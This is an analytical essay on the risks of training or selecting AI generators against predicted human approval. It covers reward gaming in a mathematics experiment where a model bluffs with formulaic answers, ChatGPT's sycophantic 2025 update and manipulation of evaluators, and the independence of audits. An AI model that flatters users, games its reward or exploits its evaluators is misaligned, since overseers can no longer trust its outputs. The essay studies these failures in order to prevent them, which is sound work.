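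*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a report from Google DeepMind, argues that optimizing less strongly is unlikely to improve safety enough to justify the lost performance, because it restricts all of an agent's planning and execution. The table supports this when a predictor is good and its rare errors are mild. But the argument only applies if stronger optimization would have improved the result. When design quality falls toward the top of the ranking, a filter can both protect against exploits and deliver better designs.

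The guarantee also depends on the original generator. *Embedded Agency* compares quantilizing to choosing at random from a large heap of apples that contains one rotten apple, and raises the question of where such trusted heaps come from. If a tenth of the generator's plans are dangerous and the predictor scores them highest, a filter that passes a tenth of the plans may pass only dangerous ones. Repeated filtering also weakens the guarantee. If a developer trains the generator to imitate the plans that pass and then filters its new output, each round can multiply a feature's frequency by up to 1/q, so ten rounds at q = 0.5 can multiply it by up to 1,024.

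### Improving the judgments

Suppose slower, better-equipped evaluators halve the standard deviation of evaluator error in the worked example, from 0.5 to 0.25. For a design chosen at 2.5 standard deviations above average, the evaluator error falls from 0.45 points to 0.12, and the design's quality rises from 1.82 to 1.92. Improving the predictor could not have reduced the evaluator error, because each improvement slightly raised that error in the chosen design.

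More careful judgments cost more, so a fixed budget buys fewer of them, but the trade may be worthwhile. If the attainable gain grows with √(ln M) for M comparisons, as Aouad and colleagues proposed, reducing 100,000 comparisons to 25,000 lowers the gain by only about 6 percent. A developer could therefore give evaluators four times as long for each comparison for the same money and lose little, provided the extra time makes their verdicts noticeably more accurate.

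Extra time alone won't help evaluators find a flaw they don't know to look for. A railway engineer checks a timetable for slack because engineers have seen what happens without it. A councillor without that experience can see the problem by making one train late in a simulation and watching the delays that follow. Expert evaluators and simulations can both improve the training data as well as the final decision.

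Another language model could write a critique that points out the missing slack. This should help most when the critique identifies something the evaluator can check, such as the minutes between two trains. But a persuasive critique of a sound plan could mislead people, especially if developers trained the critic to write critiques that evaluators like, which would repeat the original problem of optimizing for approval. A critic that improves verdicts on ordinary plans might also fail on optimized ones, just as training against more accurate judges often produced worse generators in Raychev and colleagues' tests. A fair test would follow the design of Wen and colleagues' study. People would judge optimized outputs with known answers, with and without critiques, and researchers would count how many wrong outputs they approved.

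### Putting known answers into the reward

If someone can establish the truth for a few cases, developers can build it into the reward. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, tested how few such cases are enough. They trained a 4-billion-parameter language model on school mathematics problems. The model evaluated its own solutions, so the evaluator changed during training too. For each solution, it estimated the probability that the reply to "Is the answer correct?" would be yes, and the reward was the logarithm of that probability.

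At first this worked almost as well as training on the real answers, and accuracy rose from about 30 percent to more than 90. When the researchers kept training, accuracy collapsed while the reward continued to rise. The generator was producing formulaic solutions that repeated the final answer many times or described it as "the only logical conclusion". Averaging the verdicts of four different models made the reward smoother but didn't prevent the collapse, because the generator found phrases that got favorable verdicts from most of them.

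Rentschler and Roberts then showed the evaluator the correct answer for a random share of the problems. Accuracy remained stable through the same long training when 10 percent of the evaluations included known answers, and declined only slightly when 1 percent did.

One suggested explanation is that the known answers anchor the evaluator's notion of correctness. The logarithm in the reward may also discourage bluffing. Suppose a confident phrase raises the evaluator's estimate that a wrong answer is correct from 90 to 99 percent, which adds about 0.1 to the reward. If the evaluator has seen the correct answer, that estimate might be 0.01 percent, which lowers the reward by about 9. A 1 percent chance of losing 9 roughly cancels the benefit of the phrase, and a 10 percent chance makes bluffing a clear loss. On this account, a developer who instead subtracted one point for each detected error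 would need to check many more cases to get the same effect.

The evaluator in this experiment was automatic and not frozen, and the bluffs would not have fooled a teacher who worked through the sums. The result is therefore direct evidence only about an automatic judge's errors. But the remedy should also work against evaluator error, because a known answer doesn't depend on anyone's impression of the solution. For the transit generator, developers could simulate a year of service for one practice city in 100 and subtract a large penalty whenever the timetable failed. The generator must not be able to tell which cities they will simulate, or it could learn to add slack only there. Similarly, the correct answers in the mathematics experiment appeared only in the evaluator's instructions.

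Known answers also guard against errors only in the qualities they measure. In another experiment, the researchers gave the generator the correct answer along with each problem during training, then replaced it with a random number in the test. A model trained only to match the known answers had learned to justify whatever number it received. A model rewarded for reasoning that led logically from the question to an answer solved more than 80 percent of the test problems. Simulated journeys would likewise guard against false claims about a transit generator's timetable, but evaluators would still have to judge its claims about how pleasant the stations will be.

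## Whether keeping human models out of the generator still helps

People usually review a design before anyone builds it, whatever countermeasures developers use. Their approval is the last check, and it is weaker evidence that the design is good if the design process has already adapted to what they approve of. *Thoughts on Human Models* bases its main argument for leaving human models out of AI systems on this point.

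### Approval as an independent audit

A generator that has information only about railways can win approval mainly by producing good railways, because nothing in it favors plans that look better than they are. If it also contains a model of the councillors, it can use that model to find such plans. Kumar and Garrabrant conclude that approval is better evidence of quality when the generator doesn't model the councillors.

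Suppose half of each generator's plans are sound, and councillors approve 90 percent of the sound ones. If a generator has no model of councillors, few of its flawed plans happen to hide their flaws, so councillors approve perhaps 10 percent of the flawed plans. Out of 100 plans, they approve 45 sound ones and 5 flawed ones, so 90 percent of approved plans are sound. A generator with a model of councillors might get 60 percent of its flawed plans approved. Councillors then approve 45 sound plans and 30 flawed ones, so only 60 percent of approved plans are sound.

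The human model might also help the generator produce more sound plans. But 86 percent of its plans would have to be sound for councillors' approval to be as trustworthy as it is with the other generator.

Kumar and Garrabrant express the idea in terms of mutual information, which measures how much you can learn about one thing from another. A human model increases the mutual information between the designs and the process that audits them. They compare this to a student who studies past tests instead of the material, which makes the student's score a worse measure of what they know.

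Kumar and Garrabrant argue that if developers count on a system with a good model of human preferences to respect people's wish not to be fooled, they depend heavily on it having learned this one preference correctly. If it hasn't, the developers should expect to be fooled to the extent that a bad plan that looks good is easier to compose than a good plan. They also use human judgment to check the result, so the check is least reliable in this case.

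### Pressure inside the design loop

Leaving out human models doesn't make the audit fully independent. If reviewers find a flaw in a trial design, the developers debug the system and try again. Over many versions, only the flaws that reviewers miss remain. Kumar and Garrabrant call this outer-loop optimization. They consider it less worrying than in-loop optimization, which happens while the system composes each design and so has many more opportunities to favor designs that fool people.

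A team that reviews 20 versions makes 20 decisions, while optimization against an approval predictor may use millions of scores. Debugging can also do more than reject a version, because an engineer who finds out why a timetable lacks slack may fix the cause.

Optimizing against an approval predictor brings human judgment into the design loop, because an imitation of the audit scores every candidate, even if the generator contains no explicit human model. In the example, suppose a perfect predictor discards every plan that councillors would reject. The 45 sound plans and 5 flawed ones remain, and the councillors approve all of them. The approved plans are still 90 percent sound, but the councillors' audit has added nothing because the predictor had already applied the same test. A second audit that was equally accurate but made its mistakes independently would have raised the figure to almost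 99 percent.

Further optimization can give worse results than using no predictor. Suppose the five flawed plans please councillors more than the sound ones and score one point higher. If developers train the generator with a KL penalty of 0.5 points per nat, the optimum multiplies the odds of those flawed plans by e², or about 7.4. Only 55 percent of the approved plans are then sound, compared with 60 percent for the generator with an explicit human model. Although the generator never sees data on human approval, it is trained to produce whatever scores well with a predictor that learned from such data.

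OpenAI lost part of its audit of the 2025 ChatGPT update in this way. Users' ratings were part of the reward, and the measures in its pre-launch trial included the same kind of rating. The trial's good result was therefore weak evidence that the model was good.

*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* gives a reason to keep some tests out of the optimization loop. It distinguishes rejecting AI models that fail a test from training them to pass it. In its example, someone looking for a French speaker asks a passer-by to translate a phrase, and finds one. Bob instead puts up a poster offering a million pounds to the first person who can say a particular sentence in French on the next street corner. The next passer-by looks the sentence up, so Bob learns nothing about who speaks French.

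A test can be weak even if developers keep it out of training. If one model in 100 has the aims its developers want, and such models pass twice as often as others, a model that passes has only about a 2 percent chance of having those aims. A reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, argues that some measures are more useful for training and others for testing, and that developers' ability to measure a model's aims depends on what they leave out of training.

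For transit plans, simulating late trains is useful both for rewarding the generator and for auditing its plans. Developers could reward plans that cope with some kinds of breakdown and save other kinds for the audit.

### Choosing among versions by vote

The outer loop can add substantial pressure when developers produce many versions and let people choose. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined this on Chatbot Arena, the public website whose votes Wen and colleagues used to train one of their predictors. It found that some companies anonymously tested many unreleased versions of a model there and published only the best one's score. Meta tested 27 versions in the month before it released its Llama 4 models.

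This is best-of-n selection with whole models as the candidates and the site's visitors as the scorers. Choosing one version out of 27 conveys less than 5 bits of information and can make a trait at most 27 times as likely to be in the released version. It therefore optimizes the model much less than training does, but it affects everything the model later produces.

Part of the gain is luck. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097. Arena, as the site is now called, replied correctly that the margins of error for the identical copies overlap, but a company still benefits from publishing the higher-scoring copy. If those margins of roughly 21 points are 95 percent intervals, the highest-scoring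 of 27 identical copies would score about 21 points too high on average.

The size of the benefit is in dispute. *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives inconsistent figures for its simulation, reporting a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Arena objects that the result depends on a spread of scores the researchers chose. Arena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, falling to zero as new votes arrive. Its policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (last updated in April 2026), still lets companies test several versions, but a score stays preliminary until the released model has collected enough new votes.

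Fresh votes correct for luck but not for a weakness the voters share, because a version that wins by flattering visitors will keep flattering new ones. Arena says that any non-trivial boost has to come from substantial improvements to the model, but that is true only if visitors' votes measure quality.

Singh and colleagues also ran an experiment that was closer to studying past tests. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mixtures with different shares of data from the site. As that share rose from zero to 70 percent, the model's win rate against a fixed opponent on a set of difficult questions from the site rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, while its score on a general knowledge test slipped from 66.5 to 65.9. A language model picked the winners, so the experiment doesn't show how visitors would have voted.

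OpenAI also selected its flattering April 2025 update from many candidates. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report that engineers kept the handful that did best on tests of intelligence and safety. In a trial with users, people preferred the answers of one version, called HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to continue conversations and validate the user, but the company released it. OpenAI later withdrew HH and went back to a March version that its chief executive also considered too sycophantic.

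The reward and the choice between versions both favored what users liked, so either could have contributed to the flattery. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar effect in systems that recommend posts or videos. Each version may optimize only for short-term measures such as clicks, but repeated retraining and tuning could favor versions that change users over a longer period in ways that raise profits.

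### Advice judged on the condition that the client accepts it

Since people's acceptance causes the problem, a natural solution is to remove it from the objective. Drexler proposes this for AI systems that give advice. If developers optimize advice for its results, they also optimize for acceptance, because rejected advice has no results. He suggests optimizing instead for the results the advice would have if the client accepted it. The chance of acceptance then no longer affects the objective, so the system gains nothing by manipulating the client.

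Suppose a generator can offer a city one of two transit plans. The value of each is relative to building nothing.

| Plan | Value if built | Chance that the council accepts | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sober | 10 | 50% | 5.0 |
| Polished | 6 | 95% | 5.7 |

Optimizing for expected results favors the polished plan, while Drexler's rule favors the sober one by 10 to 6. Scoring by predicted approval favors the polished plan again, because the council is almost twice as likely to accept it. If the developers multiply the chance of acceptance by a weight and add it to the plan's value, the polished plan scores higher once that weight exceeds about 8.9 points.

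The choice of presentation is even more sensitive to predicted approval. Suppose the developers have settled on the sober plan and can describe it plainly, with a 50 percent chance of acceptance, or with exaggerated forecasts, with a 90 percent chance. The plan is worth 10 points if built under either description, so Drexler's rule ranks them equally. Any positive weight on predicted approval then favors exaggeration. Drexler's loop for design work, which includes predicted approval in the score, can therefore undo the protection he proposes for advice.

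His rule has two further requirements. The value of a plan has to be estimated from something other than the client's opinion, such as a simulation. Otherwise, the evaluators' errors return through that estimate. The calculation must also assume that every client accepts. Suppose a plan is worth 10 points in a flat city and 2 in a hilly one. If equal numbers of both accept it, the average is 6. A presentation that puts off the hilly cities raises the average among those that accept to 10, although each hilly city loses the 2 points it would have gained. Training only on the results of accepted plans would reward that presentation.

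Carroll and colleagues describe a formal method for finding incentives of this kind with a diagram of causes and effects. A system has an incentive to control something if a path leads from its actions, through that thing, to its reward. When a system is rewarded for the results of its advice, a path runs through the client's decision, and Drexler's rule removes that path. With a frozen approval predictor, the path from plan to score passes through the predictor, not through any person, so on a strict reading the generator has no incentive to influence people. Training still favors features that influence people, because the predictor imitates their reactions, so the absence of a path through a person doesn't prove that a system is safe.

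Drexler warns that market competition may work against his rule. If developers measure success by demand for their systems' output, he writes, the most appealing advice will often be harmful, and without effective counter-pressure, competition will often favor systems that strongly manipulate people's choices. When customers move to the most agreeable adviser, they put outer-loop pressure on the whole industry, even if no developer trains on approval.

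OpenAI faced this kind of pressure after it released a less validating model. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told employees in a message in October 2025 that the safer version wasn't connecting with users and that competition was the strongest the company had seen. The message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year.

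### What developers lose by leaving people out

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, accepts much of the argument against human models but thinks safety work should plan for systems that have them. He argues that an AI system could behave in a vast number of ways, and each bit of information about what people want halves the possibilities. The most useful systems will have the most of this information, enough to model people. Leaving the information out therefore limits performance, and developers who accept that limit may be overtaken by those who don't, unless there is strong international coordination or one group is far ahead.

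Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge that even if developers could build an excellent system for proving theorems or manufacturing things atom by atom, they would still have to work out how to use it to make the future better, without help from a system that models what people want.

In a conversation with Garrabrant published in 2021, Shah also argued that avoiding human models sacrifices some safety. Feedback on how a system reaches its results can't be independent of human psychology, because the people who give it judge reasoning by human standards, whereas feedback on the results themselves, such as whether a bridge stands, can be fairly independent. Shah guessed, with a number he admitted inventing, that feedback on reasoning might give a physics system ten times as much information about people. It might give a marketing system only 1 percent more, because the task is already full of such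 information.

Without feedback on its reasoning, a system has to find its own ways to think, and training may produce ones that nobody understands. Garrabrant agreed that this was a real danger. He said it was a different kind of danger from manipulation and that he didn't know which was greater. He argued that the approach without human models deserved more work because so few people were pursuing it. Shah considered the approach with human oversight more than a hundred times as likely to succeed. He also thought a science system without human models would be relatively safe if it were somewhat more capable than people, but that a far more capable one might have reason to learn about people and could do so quickly.

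By then, Garrabrant's main reason for excluding human models had changed to monitoring. Inspectors examining a system's internals might be able to tell thinking about physics from thinking about people. He was much more pessimistic about their ability to tell whether a system models people to serve them or to manipulate them. If developers ban all modelling of people, inspectors have a clearer rule to enforce.

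An approval predictor weakens this argument as well. A generator that has only learned to produce persuasive designs contains no representation of people for inspectors to find, so it could pass the inspection and still exploit the councillors.

The predictor also complicates Shah's claim that how much a system models people depends mainly on its task and much less on where the feedback comes from. This seems right for feedback that helps developers check the engineering. But when developers optimize for predicted approval, winning approval becomes part of the task. Shah favors steering AI toward physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing, and adding predicted approval to a transit generator's score moves its task somewhat toward sales.

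Shah's case for oversight is strong, but it doesn't require making approval the generator's target. Engineers can examine how a generator chose its tunnel depths, and developers can correct the causes of mistakes they find. Developers can also use predicted approval only as a filter, which limits how much more common a persuasive feature can become. People's judgments still guide the system, but the generator is under much less pressure to satisfy them at the expense of quality.

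### Exploitation without intent

If a generator hits on a persuasive but fragile plan by accident, a predictor selects it and the councillors approve it, it is unclear whether anything has manipulated them. Carroll and colleagues analyse manipulation by AI systems in terms of four features:

- **Incentive:** influencing people in this way raises the system's reward during training.
- **Intent:** the system can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behavior affects some objective. This says nothing about whether it is conscious.
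- **Covertness:** people are unaware of how the system is trying to change what they do, believe or prefer.
- **Harm:** people end up worse off by some standard.

The fragile plan has at least two of these, incentive and harm. Its persuasive features raise the score, so the incentive exists in this informal sense, and the plan harms the city when one late departure holds up the line. The plan is also covert if nobody has told the council that the system chose it for its predicted approval. But there is no intent with best-of-n selection, because neither the generator nor the predictor plans to influence anyone.

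Carroll and colleagues see difficulties in both requiring intent and dropping it. There is no agreed way to measure intent in an AI system. But a definition that doesn't require intent would cover a system that did something covert and harmful once while trying random actions, which seems more like an accident.

That objection applies to a generator that produces one fragile plan in 10,000. After training has raised the share to 69 percent, as in the earlier example, the behavior is no longer an accident, but the generator may still be acting from habit, without intent. Carroll and colleagues contrast incidental behavior with a "deliberate, systematic pattern", but this generator's behavior would be systematic without being deliberate. The systematic part matters more to a developer who wants to protect the council. Intent matters mainly because a system that plans can adapt when the evaluators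 improve.

Other definitions divide the cases differently. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), which tests an interface for exposing manipulative tactics in conversations, defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a person toward an objective that is hidden from them. Telling the council that the system selected its plans for their predicted approval would make the objective less hidden, but it wouldn't add slack to the timetable.

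*Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests other ways for the law to attribute intent to a system, based on its designers' intentions, the product's purpose, the user's intentions or the system's foreseeable effects. Foreseeability, which is also used in negligence law, suits the transit generator best. Its designers wanted good railways, but anyone who optimizes strongly for predicted approval can now foresee that some designs will win approval without deserving it. Legal systems differ on whether intent should matter. Carroll and colleagues note that market manipulation must be intentional to be illegal in the United States, but not in the United Kingdom.

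### Which systems the question still concerns

In 2019, Kumar and Garrabrant suggested that an AI system trained in a computer-generated virtual world would be much less likely to develop human models than one trained on human text and video. Developers of general-purpose systems have mostly trained them on human text. A language model has therefore learned a great deal about people before anyone uses it to design a railway, and leaving out an explicit human model doesn't remove that information.

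It is still possible to keep human models out of specialized generators. Shah's example of scientific work without human models was AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and systems that lay out tracks or shape mechanical parts could be similar. For these systems, as for general models, the consequences depend on what the system is optimized for as well as on its training data.

| | Scored by simulations or formal tests | Scored by predicted approval |
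|---|---|---|
| **Generator without information about people** | Approval by people is a largely independent check | The generator can acquire features that work on people in general |
| **Generator trained on human text** | Scoring doesn't reward persuasion, but the generator may imitate manipulative writing | The generator can also draw on what it has learned about people and adapt to particular readers |

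Leaving out human models still helps in both columns of the table, because the generator can then pick up what persuades people only through the scores used in selection and training. But the independent audit that Kumar and Garrabrant wanted is possible only in the upper-left cell. A developer who builds a generator without human data and then trains it hard on predicted approval ends up with a less useful generator and loses much of the benefit of leaving human models out.

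For a language model, what it is optimized for may matter more than any attempt to remove what it has learned about people. If a proof checker scores its proofs, knowing about people doesn't help it get a false proof accepted, because the checker applies only formal rules. No such test fully covers a transit plan, so people still have to judge part of it, and the model can use everything it has read about what impresses them.

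Some design services will combine both kinds of generator, using a specialized system to lay out the lines and a language model to write the case for them. The developers could score the layout only on simulated journeys, cost and safety, and have the language model report those results in a fixed format. The audit of the engineering would then keep much of its independence. If they instead let an approval predictor choose between complete packages, it would also be choosing the layout, and could pick one with a tight timetable because its map looks attractive.
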